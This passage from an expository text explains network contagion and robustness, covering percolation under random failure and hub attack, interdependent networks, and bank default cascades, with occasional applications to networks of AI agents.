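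Clustering therefore helps a contagion spread when a single source almost never suffices, a second source makes a large difference, nodes have few neighbours, and active nodes influence others only briefly. When *p₁* is higher or influence lasts longer, clustering mostly slows the contagion and sometimes stops it entirely. Wan and colleagues point out that Centola's experiment had several of the features that favour clustering. His participants had few neighbours, and an emailed invitation probably loses its influence quickly. Some AI agents may also meet these conditions, since *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) found larger cascades on clustered networks in a simulation with 30 agents.

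Cascades can also need both reach and reinforcement. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) models firms that copy more successful neighbours. Large cascades became likely only after random rewiring shortened the paths through the network. When firms copied only if they had at least two successful neighbours, cascades also needed a large enough group of initial adopters close together.

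### Which link to cut

Cutting the extra link 1–9 from the 16-node ring lengthens the simple contagion from three steps to four but does not affect the complex one. Cutting links 6–8 and 11–13 in the original ring stops the complex contagion at 12 nodes and does not slow the simple one. An operator who cuts the wrong links therefore loses useful connections without gaining protection.

The effect of a cut also depends on which other links remain. If links 6–8 and 11–13 are missing but the long link 1–9 is present, node 9 has two active neighbours, node 1 through the long link and node 7 through the ring. It becomes active, and the cascade fills the whole ring in seven steps, just as it would with no links cut. The long link, which is harmless in the intact ring, is now the only way for the complex contagion to get past the two breaks.

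The barrier is also weaker if nodes sometimes adopt after exposure to a single source. With links 6–8, 11–13 and 1–9 removed, nodes 8 to 11 each have one active neighbour. If each has a 5% chance of becoming active at every step, the first will become active after about five steps on average, and the rest will follow. If each gets only one such chance, the barrier holds 81% of the time. Whether a cut stops a cascade or only delays it can therefore depend on how long an active node keeps influencing its neighbours.

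For AI agents, the best links to cut therefore depend on how readily the agents accept what they receive. If agents repeat a false claim after reading it once, a single link between two teams can spread it, so that link is the one to cut. If they wait for two sources, the overlapping links within and between teams matter more. A developer could make agents wait for two sources, but this offers little protection if both copied the claim from the same document. The network would then show two active neighbours even though the information came from one source.

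## Why do some networks survive random failures but not the loss of their hubs?

On the 16-node ring, an operator could see which links to cut. In a network of thousands of nodes, the usual question is cruder. How many nodes can fail before the network as a whole stops working? To answer this, percolation theory treats a node as useful only while it belongs to the giant component. A mail server that can reach only two others is of little use, even if it is running perfectly.

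### When the giant component disappears

As in Watts's model, the node at the far end of a link has degree *k* with probability *kP(k)/c*. Its own average degree is therefore *E[k²]/E[k]*, where *E* stands for the average over all nodes. One of its links is the one that led to it, so it needs at least one more for the path to continue. In a large network with random wiring, a giant component exists if

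*E[k²]/E[k] > 2*

This is Watts's cascade condition for a network in which every node is vulnerable.

Now suppose that a fraction *f* of the nodes fails at random. The node at the end of a link still has *E[k²]/E[k]* − 1 other links on average, but only a share 1 − *f* of them lead to a working node. The giant component disappears when the product of these two numbers falls to 1, which happens at the critical fraction

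*f_c = 1 − 1/(E[k²]/E[k] − 1)*

Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived this formula by a slightly different route in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000). It holds for any degree distribution, but only if nodes are otherwise linked at random, because the derivation ignores short loops.

For a random graph, *E[k²]* = *c² + c*, so the critical fraction is 1 − 1/*c*. With an average degree of 4, this is 75%, at which point the surviving nodes have an average of one link each to other survivors. The giant component shrinks smoothly before then, from 98% of the nodes at the start to 80% of the survivors when half the nodes have failed and 31% when 70% have failed.

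Scale-free networks can lose far more. If the exponent *γ* of the degree distribution is below 3, *E[k²]* has no upper limit. The larger the network, the larger its biggest hubs, and because the formula squares each degree, a few hubs dominate the average. Cohen and colleagues estimated that the largest degree in a network of *N* nodes grows as *N^(1/(γ−1))*. With *γ* = 2.5, which was then the usual estimate for the Internet, and a smallest degree of 1, their approximation gives these values:

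| Nodes | Largest degree | *E[k²]/E[k]* | Fraction that must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 89% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Random failures mostly hit nodes with one or two links, and losing these disconnects almost no other nodes. The few surviving hubs hold the rest of the network together. However, Cohen and colleagues found that the giant component becomes very thin long before it disappears, so the network survives only in a weak sense.

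The result also depends on the size of the hubs. In *Network robustness and fragility*, also from 2000, Callaway, Newman and colleagues used a power law with the same exponent but made degrees much above 100 very rare, which lowered the critical fraction to about 83%. Real nodes can maintain only a limited number of links, so this figure may be more realistic for many systems.

### Losing links, and spreading harm

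Links can fail while the nodes at their ends keep working. Let *β* be the average number of working links per node in a random graph, and *S* the share of all nodes in the giant component. A node is outside the giant component if none of its working links leads there. With Poisson degrees, the probability of this is *e^(−βS)*, so

*S = 1 − exp(−βS)*

Callaway and colleagues' general equations reduce to this one for a random graph. If *β* is 1 or less, the only solution is *S* = 0. The giant component holds 58% of the nodes when *β* = 1.5 and 80% when *β* = 2. A random graph with average degree 4 therefore keeps 80% of its nodes connected after losing half its links at random. If it loses half its nodes instead, the giant component holds 80% of the survivors, which is 40% of the original network.

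The same equation describes simple contagion in the independent-cascade model, where activation succeeds on each link with probability *q*. If we delete every link on which activation would fail, each node keeps an average of *β = qc* links, and the cascade reaches exactly the nodes still connected to the seed. *S* is both the probability that a random seed sets off a large cascade and the share of nodes that such a cascade reaches. With ten links per node and *q* = 0.2, both are 80%. With *q* = 0.15 they are 58%, and with *q* at or below 0.1 no large cascade occurs.

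Whether a giant component is good or bad therefore depends on what the links carry. Callaway and colleagues point out that the threshold at which a network can distribute something widely is also the threshold at which a disease can become an epidemic. In the scale-free network of a million nodes, random failures would have to remove 99% of the nodes to break up a useful service, but random vaccination would also have to cover 99% of them to prevent an epidemic. When one AI agent sends its summaries to another, the same link can deliver both correct and false figures, so a fleet with enough working links to be useful may also have enough to spread errors.

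### Removing the hubs first

Attackers choose their targets deliberately. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, *Nature*, 2000) compared random failure with the removal of the best-connected nodes first. It tested both on a random graph and a scale-free network grown by preferential attachment, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. It also tested them on maps of 6,209 of the separately run networks that make up the Internet and of 325,729 web pages.

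"Error and attack tolerance of complex networks" measured the average number of steps between nodes and the size of the largest connected cluster as nodes were removed. When 5% of nodes failed at random, the average path in the scale-free network did not get longer. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. On the Internet map, removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on path length, while removing the same number of hubs more than tripled it.

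The scale-free network fell apart after Albert and colleagues removed about 18% of its nodes, starting with the most connected. The web sample fell apart at 6.7% and the Internet map at about 3%, which was fewer than 200 of its 6,209 nodes. Under random failure, the scale-free network only shrank, as nodes broke off one or two at a time. Even after 45% of its nodes had failed, the large cluster survived and no other fragment had more than 11 nodes.

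Albert and colleagues' threshold for the random graph, about 28% for both random failure and attack, is wrong or mislabelled. The formula above gives 75% for random failure at this average degree, and 28% is much closer to what an attack should produce. Callaway and colleagues' method gives about 36% for an attacker who ranks the nodes once and removes them in order, and re-ranking them after every removal, as Albert and colleagues did, should lower it. *Nature* printed an *Erratum* (2001) to the paper, and Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, shows separate curves for the two kinds of removal. A random graph is therefore also more vulnerable to attack than to random failure, but the gap is much wider in a scale-free network.

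*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) showed theoretically that removing hubs damages a network in two ways. First, it destroys a large share of the links. Removing the top fraction *p* of nodes by number of links removes a fraction *p^((γ−2)/(γ−1))* of all link ends, so for *γ* = 2.5 removing the top 1% of nodes removes about 22% of them. Second, the remaining network lacks the hubs that made it so tolerant of random loss.

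Together, these two effects break the network when the share of link ends destroyed with the hubs reaches the share of links the remaining network can lose at random. With *γ* = 2.5 and a smallest degree of 1, Cohen and colleagues' equation puts this point at the removal of the top 5.6% of nodes, those with more than about seven links. Their removal destroys 38% of the link ends, and without them the network can withstand random loss of only 38% of its links, down from 99%. Paths also become very long before the break. Near the threshold, the average distance grows with the square root of the cluster's size, so in a cluster of 10,000 nodes it is on the order of 100 steps instead of fewer than ten.

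How fragile a network is to the loss of its hubs depends partly on the measure used. Callaway and colleagues found that removing about 1% of the nodes destroys the giant component when *γ* = 2.7. But an attacker has to remove every node with more than about ten links, and by that measure the network looks sturdy. In a network of 10 million nodes, that is about 100,000 separate targets, and this number matters more than the percentage if each attack takes substantial resources.

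In simulations on an Internet map of 6,470 nodes, *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* found that an attack on the hubs became far less effective if the attacker overlooked the biggest one. That hub had 1,458 links, while the largest in a comparable preferential-attachment model had 386. This helps defenders, who may be able to protect one node but not hundreds. If the links carry a disease or a false claim, a vaccination programme that misses the biggest hub may likewise achieve little.

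### Does the real Internet have an Achilles' heel?

All these results concern networks with random wiring or maps that contain only nodes and links. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argued that the physical Internet is neither random nor vulnerable in this way. They use "robust yet fragile" in the same sense as Watts, and economists have since applied the phrase to networks of banks. Doyle and colleagues disagree with Albert and colleagues about which shocks are dangerous.

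Doyle and colleagues start their argument with the limits of router hardware. A router, the device that passes data from one part of the Internet to another, can process only a limited amount of data per second, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones, but not many fast ones. Long cables are also expensive, so operators collect the traffic of many users near the edge of the network and carry it over a few fast lines. A sensible design therefore puts routers with many links at the edge and routers with a few very fast links in the core. Doyle and colleagues checked this against Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, whose operators published its exact layout. Its core linked routers in 11 cities, each with only a few connections, and there were no hubs near it.

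The degree distribution is not enough to tell the difference. Doyle and colleagues drew four small networks with exactly the same node degrees but different wiring. They scored each network by multiplying the degrees at the two ends of every link and adding up the products, so the score is high when hubs link to other hubs. As a fraction of the highest possible score, a network typical of preferential attachment scored 0.61 and one modelled on Abilene scored 0.34. Networks that score as low as the Abilene one almost never arise by chance, so theories that average over random networks leave them out.

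Doyle and colleagues calculated how much traffic two of the networks could carry under realistic limits on router capacity. The Abilene-like network could carry 576 billion bits per second. The network with the highest possible score could carry only about 5 billion, because its central hubs became bottlenecks. When they deleted the most damaging routers one by one, the hub-centred network was fragile, as Albert and colleagues would expect. But even after substantial damage, the Abilene-like network carried more traffic than the intact hub-centred one. It was hurt most by losing core routers with few links, which an attacker targeting the most connected routers would have missed.

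This analysis draws on Carlson and Doyle's earlier idea of highly optimized tolerance. Engineers design a system to withstand the disturbances they expect, within limits of cost and technology. The resulting system handles those disturbances very well but can be highly vulnerable to others. Such trade-offs can also produce power laws, so finding a power law is not evidence that a network grew by preferential attachment.

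On this account, the Internet's weakness lies in the rules its parts use to cooperate. These rules work well when a component disappears, since traffic finds another route, but much less well when a component keeps running and misbehaves. Doyle and colleagues call the first case "failing off" and the second "failing on", with worms, viruses, spam and denial-of-service attacks as examples of failing on. Percolation models cover only failing off. The distinction also matters for AI agents, because an agent that stops is easier to notice and replace than one that keeps working on false instructions.

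Not everyone thought this settled the matter. In *Re*, an October post to a mailing list for network operators, sgorman1 (2005) accepted that the scale-free model does not describe the Internet but had seen no refutation of the empirical findings, and objected that the critics' earlier work relied on simulated networks or on samples of Abilene. The post is an informal reply, which sgorman1 wrote before reading the new paper.

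The objection has some merit. Albert and colleagues used a map in which each node is a whole network, such as an Internet provider, and a link means that two networks exchange traffic. Limits on what one router can handle do not apply to a company that owns thousands of routers, so a hub with 1,458 links is plausible. Doyle and colleagues themselves note that higher layers of the Internet, such as links between web pages, face far fewer physical constraints. Their case is strong for the physical network of routers, because they had exact data for Abilene and measurements of other networks that supported the same conclusion. They do not show that the map of providers has no critical hubs.

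Albert and colleagues measured only whether providers could still reach each other after an attack, not how much traffic they could carry. Both sides' calculations could be correct, since the percolation formulas describe networks wired at random and Doyle and colleagues showed that at least one important network is not wired that way. To identify the nodes whose failure matters most, an analyst therefore needs to know where the hubs sit and what they do, as well as each node's degree. When agents all rent one foundation model, that model is clearly the central hub, whatever the degree distribution.

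### Two networks that need each other

The networks discussed so far stand alone, but a power station may need a communications network to control it, and that network needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) analyses what happens when two networks depend on each other in this way. It illustrates the danger with a blackout in which the loss of one power station disabled servers, whose failure shut down further stations, until more than half the system had failed.

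In the model, networks A and B have the same number of nodes, and each node in A is paired with one node in B. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network. If some nodes in A fail at random, their partners in B fail too. The failures also break A into pieces, and every node outside its giant component stops working, along with its partner. Those losses break B into pieces, which disables more nodes in B and their partners in A, and so on until no more nodes fail.

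For two random graphs with the same average degree *c*, the share of nodes *M* that still work at the end satisfies

*M = (1 − f)(1 − exp(−cM))²*

The bracketed exponential term is the chance that a node is connected to the working part of one network. It is squared because the node and its partner must both be connected. Once the survivors' average degree, (1 − *f*)*c*, falls below about 2.46, the only solution is *M* = 0, whereas a single random graph breaks up only when it falls below 1. With an average degree of 4, the failure of 39% of the nodes in A destroys both networks, while a single network would survive until 75% had failed.

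The two cases also differ in how the end comes. The giant component of a single network shrinks to nothing as failures approach the threshold, while the working part of the paired networks is still large just before it vanishes. If 38% of the nodes in A fail, 37% of nodes still work when the process stops. If 40% fail, none do. Buldyrev and colleagues' equations give this sequence for the second case:

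| Stage | Nodes still working |
|---|---|
| Initial failure | 60% |
| 1 (A breaks up) | 53% |
| 2 (B breaks up) | 43% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 13 | 18% |
| 14 | 11% |
| 15 | 0% |

Between stages 3 and 11 the networks lose only about two percentage points per stage, so an observer might easily conclude that the worst was over. Closer to the threshold, this slow phase lasts longer and chance matters more. In simulations just past the threshold, with 128,000 nodes per network, some pairs of networks kept a working core and others disintegrated completely.

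Hubs protect a single network from random failures but make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable to them. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of networks that all had an average degree of 4, and the pairs with more unequal degrees broke up after fewer random failures. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node does. For the same average degree, a network with large hubs must also have more nodes with very few links, and these are the first to be disconnected.

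Full one-to-one dependence is an extreme assumption, since many power stations have backup controls and many servers have batteries. Parshani and Buldyrev, whose work *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) cites, found that weakening the coupling turns the abrupt collapse into a gradual one. A small extension of the equation shows where the change happens. Let only a share *d* of the nodes in each network have a partner, and let the same fraction *f* fail at random in both. Then

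*M = (1 − f) g [1 − d + d(1 − f) g]*, where *g = 1 − exp(−cM)*

When nodes have four links on average, the system collapses gradually if fewer than half of them have partners and abruptly if more do. It collapses after 22% of the nodes in each network fail if every node has a partner, 50% if half do, and 67% if a quarter do. Giving some nodes an independent backup therefore lets the system survive more failures. If more than half have one, the collapse is also gradual, so operators can see it coming.

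The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also contrasts the continuous breakdown of isolated networks with the abrupt breakdown of interdependent ones. In the blackout example, one power station failed, not 39% of them. The percolation model would predict total collapse from one failure only if the system were already very close to its threshold, so overloaded power lines or human errors may explain more of the blackout.

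The back-and-forth process also requires dependence in both directions. An agent that reads a user's mailbox needs the mail service, which doesn't need the agent, so a mail failure spreads to the agent and stops there. The danger would be greater if the mail provider relied on AI agents to diagnose and repair its servers, and those agents needed the same mail service or login system to work.

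## How does one bank's default bring down another?

In the percolation models, a node either works or fails. But a bank that fails can usually still repay part of its debts, and its lender can lose some money and carry on. Models of bank default therefore have to track sums of money as well as links, starting from each bank's balance sheet.

### Four lines of a balance sheet

A bank's outside assets, such as mortgages and bonds, are claims on people and firms that are not in the network. Its interbank loans are what other banks owe it. Its debts are what it owes to other banks and to outsiders such as depositors. Its equity is the difference, which belongs to the shareholders:

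*equity = outside assets + interbank loans − debts*

If a bank's assets lose value, it still owes the same debts, so its equity absorbs the loss first. If the loss is larger than the equity, the bank is insolvent, meaning it could not repay everyone even by selling everything it has. Strictly speaking, a bank defaults only when it misses a payment, but *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) notes that models often treat insolvency as default.

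One bank's interbank loan is another bank's debt, so a borrower's default becomes the lender's loss. Each link in these models therefore runs from borrower to lender. (Trouble can also travel the other way, when lenders withdraw their money and leave a sound borrower short of cash.)

Suppose that bank A owes bank B 10, B owes bank C 10, and C owes 10 to outsiders:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
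| Outside assets | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Interbank loans | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Debts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equity | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A then loses 7 of its outside assets. It has 4 left, so it pays B 4 instead of 10. B now has 3 of its own and 4 from A, so it pays C 7. C has 2 of its own and 7 from B, so it pays the outsiders 9. All three banks have failed, although only A lost any outside assets.

The loss shrinks at each step because each bank's equity absorbs part of it. A's shareholders lose 1, B's lose 3, C's lose 2, and the outsiders lose the remaining 1, for a total of 7. A fails if it loses more than 1, B fails only if A loses more than 4, and C fails only if A loses more than 6. If C had had outside assets of 4 instead of 2, its assets would have come to 11, it would have paid its debts in full, and the cascade would have ended with B.

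### Who pays what when everyone owes everyone

The rule in this example is that each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, applied it to any network of debts. Let *Lᵢ* be bank *i*'s total debt, *eᵢ* its outside assets, and *πⱼᵢ* the share of bank *j*'s debt that it owes to bank *i*. Bank *i* then pays

*pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵢ pⱼ)*

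The formula follows bankruptcy law. No bank pays out more than it has, shareholders get nothing until the bank has repaid its creditors, and a failed bank's creditors split what it has in proportion to what it owes each of them.

In a chain, we can calculate A's payment first and work down. If C also owed money to A, this would no longer work, because A's payment would depend on C's, which depends on B's, which depends on A's. Eisenberg and Noe call a set of payments that satisfies the formula for every bank at once a clearing vector, and prove that at least one always exists. To see why, start by assuming that every bank pays in full, and apply the formula to all of them repeatedly. Payments never rise from one round to the next and cannot fall below zero, so they converge to a solution.

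There can be more than one solution if no money enters the system. Suppose two banks owe each other 1 and neither has any cash. Both can pay nothing, since neither receives anything to pay with, or both can pay 1, since each then receives exactly what it owes. They can also both pay any amount in between. If one of the banks has a single cent, both must pay in full, because a bank with unpaid debts may not keep the cent. Eisenberg and Noe proved that the solution is unique under a mild condition that rules out such cashless groups. Stachurski (2022), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed that the condition is unnecessary if we assume that banks with no cash, and no way of receiving any, pay nothing.

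When debts form a loop, repeated application of the formula can go on forever, with payments shrinking by ever smaller amounts. Eisenberg and Noe's own method, the fictitious default algorithm, always finishes. A 1999 draft of their paper, which a Bloomberg representative sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and which Bleicher's *Meeting with Bloomberg LP* (2010) includes, describes it in detail. On the three banks, it works as follows:

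1. Assume that every bank pays in full. A has only 4, so it fails, while B would have 13 and C would have 12.
2. Recalculate with A in default. A pays 4, so B has 7 and fails, while C would still have 12.
3. Recalculate with A and B in default. B pays 7, so C has 9 and fails.
4. Recalculate with all three in default. The payments are 4, 7 and 9, and there are no new failures, so the algorithm stops.

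In a loop, each recalculation means solving a set of linear equations for the banks that have failed so far. Every round except the last adds at least one failure, so a network of *n* banks needs at most about *n* rounds. Trying every combination of failed banks would mean solving up to 2ⁿ sets of equations, which is more than a billion for 30 banks. The rounds also distinguish A, which fails even if everyone else pays, from B and C, which fail only because other banks do.

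Eisenberg and Noe give the example of Kuwait's al-Manakh stock market, which collapsed in 1982 after prices fell by 40%. Traders had been paying one another with post-dated cheques. About 29,000 of these were outstanding, and the traders' debts to one another came to more than four times the country's GDP. The authorities looked for the payments that would return as much as possible to creditors without anyone paying more than they had. Eisenberg and Noe proved that such payments always form a clearing vector. When the clearing vector is unique, giving some creditors' repayments more weight than others' does not change the payments.

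In this model, default redistributes losses but does not add to them, though changes in total assets can hide this. In the three-bank example, a loss of 7 reduces total assets by 16, from 36 to 20, because the same missing money is counted again at each bank it passes through. Eisenberg and Noe warn that changes in total asset values can be highly misleading for a group of closely linked companies.

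### Banks as nodes with thresholds

Eisenberg and Noe's method needs a list of every debt, which regulators often lack. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) instead adapts Watts's threshold model to work out what to expect when the links between banks are random.

In their main version, lenders recover nothing from a failed borrower, which makes default much more destructive. They defend this as realistic in the middle of a crisis, when nobody knows how much a failed bank will repay or when. In the chain of three banks, if A loses 2, it has 9 and owes 10. Under Eisenberg and Noe's rule, B loses 1 and survives. If B instead recovers nothing from A, it has 3 and owes 10, so it fails. C then has only its own 2 and fails as well.

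Each bank in Gai and Kapadia's simulations has assets of 100, of which 80 are outside assets and 20 are loans to other banks. Its equity is 4, a figure based on the 2005 accounts of large international financial institutions. It divides its interbank loans equally among its borrowers. If it has *j* borrowers and one fails, it loses 20/*j*, so it fails if

*20/j > 4*, which means *j < 5*

Suppose a bank with equity of 4 has lent 20 to other banks in equal amounts and recovers nothing from a borrower that defaults. If it has four borrowers and one defaults, the bank loses 5 and fails. If it has five, it loses 4, which its equity just covers. In general, the bank fails when the share of its borrowers that default exceeds its equity divided by its interbank loans, which is 20% here. Watts had to assume a threshold, but Gai and Kapadia can calculate one from published accounts. AI agents have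 no balance sheets, so anyone who applies a threshold model to them has to measure their thresholds some other way.

Gai and Kapadia also give the links a direction. The number of banks it lends to determines whether a bank is vulnerable to a single failure, and the number it borrows from determines how many others it can hurt. In their random network these two numbers are independent, and both have the same average, *z*. A newly failed bank therefore has *z* lenders on average, and the branching ratio is *z* times the probability that a lender has four borrowers or fewer. By coincidence, this works out to the same formula as in Watts's example with a threshold of 0.18, so in a very large network large cascades are again possible only if *z* is between about 1.0 and 5.8. Solving the model for such a network gives these values:

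| Average number of borrowers | Chance that one failure sets off a large cascade | Share of banks that then fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 78% | 94% |
| 4 | 71% | 98% |
| 5 | 45% | 99% |
| 5.5 | 19% | over 99% |
| 6 | 0% | none |

As in Watts's model, the chance of a cascade rises and then falls, but the damage done by a cascade keeps growing until cascades no longer occur.

### What the simulations found

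Gai and Kapadia simulated networks of 1,000 banks. For each value of *z*, they drew 1,000 random networks and, in each one, wiped out all the outside assets of one randomly chosen bank, as a huge fraud might. They counted the result as contagion only if more than 5% of the banks failed. Contagion was most frequent, at about 80%, when *z* was between 3 and 4, which agrees with the calculation above.

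Contagion also occurred in networks with more links than the theory for very large networks allows. When *z* was above 8, it never occurred in more than five of 1,000 draws, but each time every bank failed. In a network of 1,000 banks, a few early failures are enough to give some otherwise safe banks two failed borrowers. In simulations with 10,000 banks, contagion occurred over a slightly narrower range of *z*.

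The results are very sensitive to equity. With equity of 3 instead of 4, banks with up to six borrowers are vulnerable, and the upper limit of the range in a very large network rises from 5.8 to about 9.1. With equity of 5, only banks with up to three borrowers are vulnerable, and the limit falls to about 3.9. A common shock can therefore make contagion more likely without causing any failures itself. Suppose banks have seven borrowers on average, and a fall in house prices costs each bank 1% of its assets. Every bank survives, with its equity reduced from 4 to 3, but the chance that one bank's failure would set off a large cascade rises from almost zero to about 82%.

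This is why Gai and Kapadia warned in March 2008, six months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, that it was unwise to judge a financial system by the shocks it had already survived. The later version, *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010), repeats the warning in the past tense, referring to the shocks that banks had survived before 2007. However, their model did not predict the crisis.

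### Partial recovery, bankruptcy costs and unequal loans

Assuming that lenders recover nothing is the least realistic part of the model, and the results depend heavily on how much they recover. *A Network Model of Super-Systemic Crises* (Gai and Kapadia, 2009) adds a variable *λ* for the share of a loan that the lender loses when the borrower defaults. One default then costs a lender with *j* borrowers 20*λ*/*j*, so a bank with equity of 4 is vulnerable only if *j* is less than 5*λ*. If lenders always recover at least 40%, no bank with more than two borrowers is vulnerable. The branching ratio then never exceeds 0.84, however many links there are, so in a very large network a single failure cannot set off a large cascade.

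In their 2008 simulations, Gai and Kapadia let the recovery rate vary from one failure to the next. They assumed that a failed bank's lenders lose its shortfall, which is the loss left after its equity is gone, plus half of the rest of its interbank debt. The second part represents bankruptcy costs, which come to at most about 10% of an average bank's assets, in line with an estimate from actual bank failures.

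Suppose a bank has equity of 4, owes 20 to other banks, and has lent 5 to each of four borrowers. If one borrower repays nothing, the bank's equity covers 4 of the loss, leaving a shortfall of 1. Bankruptcy costs then take half of the remaining 19, so its lenders lose 10.5. If the bank had lent all 20 to the borrower that failed, its shortfall would be 16 and its lenders would lose 18. Bankruptcy costs turn even a small shortfall into a large loss, and banks that depend on one or two borrowers pass on most of what they owe as losses. In the simulations, contagion was less frequent than when lenders recovered nothing, but it still occurred.

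The two models therefore differ mostly in the cost of default itself. If default costs nothing, as in Eisenberg and Noe's model, shareholders and outside creditors together never lose more than the original shock. If bankruptcy destroys value, each failure adds to the total loss, so a cascade can cost far more than the loss that started it.

The other simplifying assumption is that a bank's loans are all the same size. A bank that lends 2 to each of ten borrowers can survive the failure of any one of them. If it instead lends 5 to one and splits 15 among the other nine, its total exposure is the same, but the failure of its largest borrower brings it down. Unequal loans therefore make contagion possible in networks with more links than equal loans would allow. In a very large network, a cascade from a single failure spreads only through loans big enough for one default to wipe out the lender's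 equity, so a supervisor learns more from counting those loans than from counting all of them. Differences in equity between banks also widen the range of connectivity in which contagion is possible, as differences in thresholds do in Watts's model.

Gai and Kapadia also assume that a bank's total interbank lending does not depend on how many borrowers it has. If banks with more borrowers lend more in total, but less than proportionately, each loan still gets smaller as the number of borrowers rises. The main results then still hold, but contagion can occur over a wider range of connectivity.

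### How much contagion real banks show

Researchers have also run default models on real or estimated data about which banks lend to which. They usually let one bank fail, subtract the losses from its lenders' equity, and repeat until the failures stop. The studies that Gai and Kapadia cite found limited scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. In Italy, only a fairly small share of banks could set off contagion, but the worst cases affected large parts of the system. Caccioli's review, written 17 years later, reports that models calibrated to real interbank networks typically produce little contagion.

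Gai and Kapadia instead argue that serious contagion is rare in rich countries because their financial systems lie near or above the upper limit of the range, where cascades are infrequent but enormous. They support this with a study of payments between banks in which the average degree was 15. But rarity alone doesn't distinguish such a system from one where contagion is impossible. A bank with 15 equal loans would lose all its equity only if three of its borrowers failed, so under the model's own assumptions such a network is far outside the range in which a single failure can spread. Their argument requires either thinner equity or much more unequal loans, and the average degree measures neither.

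The data and the standard calculation may also make real networks look safer than they are. Banks generally report interbank loans for a single day each quarter, which leaves out loans made and repaid within a day. National supervisors generally do not see what foreign banks have lent to the banks they supervise. The standard calculation counts only losses on unpaid loans, so it misses the losses that spread when failing banks sell their assets and push down the value of everyone else's.

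## Do more links make a financial system safer or more fragile?

Each extra loan between banks gives losses another route to spread, but a bank that splits the same lending among more borrowers loses less when one of them fails. Economists have built models in which more links make the system safer and models in which they make it more fragile. The size of the initial loss explains much of the disagreement.

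### Sharing a loss among many banks

Allen and Gale's *Financial Contagion* (2000) made the classic case for more links. In their model, banks in four regions, A to D, keep some of their customers' money in cash and put the rest into long-term investments, which lose much of their value if sold early. Nobody knows in advance which regions' customers will want their money early, so banks hold deposits in other regions. A region that needs more cash than usual can then draw on one that needs less.

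This works as long as there is enough cash in total. Suppose region A needs a little extra and the other three have none to spare. Every bank would rather withdraw its deposits from other banks than sell its investments at a loss. When they all withdraw at once, the withdrawals cancel out and A gets no help. If A's extra need is large enough, its banks fail, and deposits held in them are no longer worth their full value.

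In a ring, only D's banks hold deposits in A, so they take the whole loss that A's banks pass on. If they can't absorb it, they fail too. They sell their investments at a loss, which increases the loss they pass to C, and C's banks then cause B's to fail. If every region instead holds deposits in all the others, B, C and D each take a smaller loss. For some settings in which every region's banks fail in the ring, only A's banks then fail, even though total deposits between regions are 50% higher. If the regions form two separate pairs, A can cause its partner B to fail but cannot harm C or D.

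The banks in this model assume the shortage cannot happen, so they keep no extra cash for it. A's loss also has an upper limit, because once its banks fail, all their customers withdraw, and a larger shortage would not increase the loss. The model therefore cannot show what happens when the first loss is very large.

### When the loss is too large to share

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that the size of a loss can reverse the ranking of networks from safest to most fragile. The banks in their model all owe the same total amount and differ only in whom they owe.

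Suppose that each of ten banks earns 21 from its investments and owes 20 to depositors. It also owes 18 to other banks and has lent them 18. It must pay its depositors before it pays other banks. Each bank therefore has a surplus of 1, and the ten together have 10. Now one bank loses some of its earnings. The number of banks that fail, including that one, depends on the pattern of debts:

| Pattern of debts | One bank loses 6 | One bank loses 15 |
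|---|---|---|
| Each bank owes 2 to every other bank (complete network) | 1 | 10 |
| Each bank owes 18 to the next one (ring) | 5 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, with equal debts inside each | 5 | 5 |

If the loss is 6, the bank's own surplus covers 1 and it is 5 short. In the complete network, its nine lenders lose about 0.56 each, which their surpluses cover. In the ring, one lender loses all 5. It covers 1 and is 4 short, the next is 3 short, and so on until the sixth bank just manages to pay.

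A loss of 15 exceeds all ten surpluses combined. In the complete network, it uses up every bank's surplus and all ten fail, while depositors lose the remaining 5. In the divided network, only the five surpluses in the first bank's group can absorb the loss, so that group's depositors lose 10, but the other group is untouched. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the surpluses and the depositors' claims as two shock absorbers. Dense links make the best use of the surpluses, while weak links push more of a large loss onto depositors. Dividing the network therefore saves banks partly at the depositors' expense. The number of failures still matters because a failing bank in this model abandons long-term projects that would have paid off.

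The switch happens when the loss exceeds *n(a − v)*, where *n* is the number of banks, *a* is what each normally earns and *v* is what it owes depositors. In the example, this threshold is 10. If several banks suffer equal losses, the total counts, so a common shock that causes two losses of 6 brings down every bank in the complete network, although a single loss of 6 would not.

A single loss larger than the surplus of the entire system would be almost impossible among thousands of equal banks, but it is more plausible when one bank is very large. A bank that makes up half the system would reach this point by losing twice its normal surplus, while one that makes up a hundredth would have to lose a hundred times its normal surplus.

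A fully connected network can switch from safe to fragile with little warning. In simulations from *Contingent Convertible Bonds in Financial Networks* (2020), contagion in the ring and in partly connected networks grew with the size of the loss, but in the fully connected network it stayed near zero up to a critical loss and then jumped.

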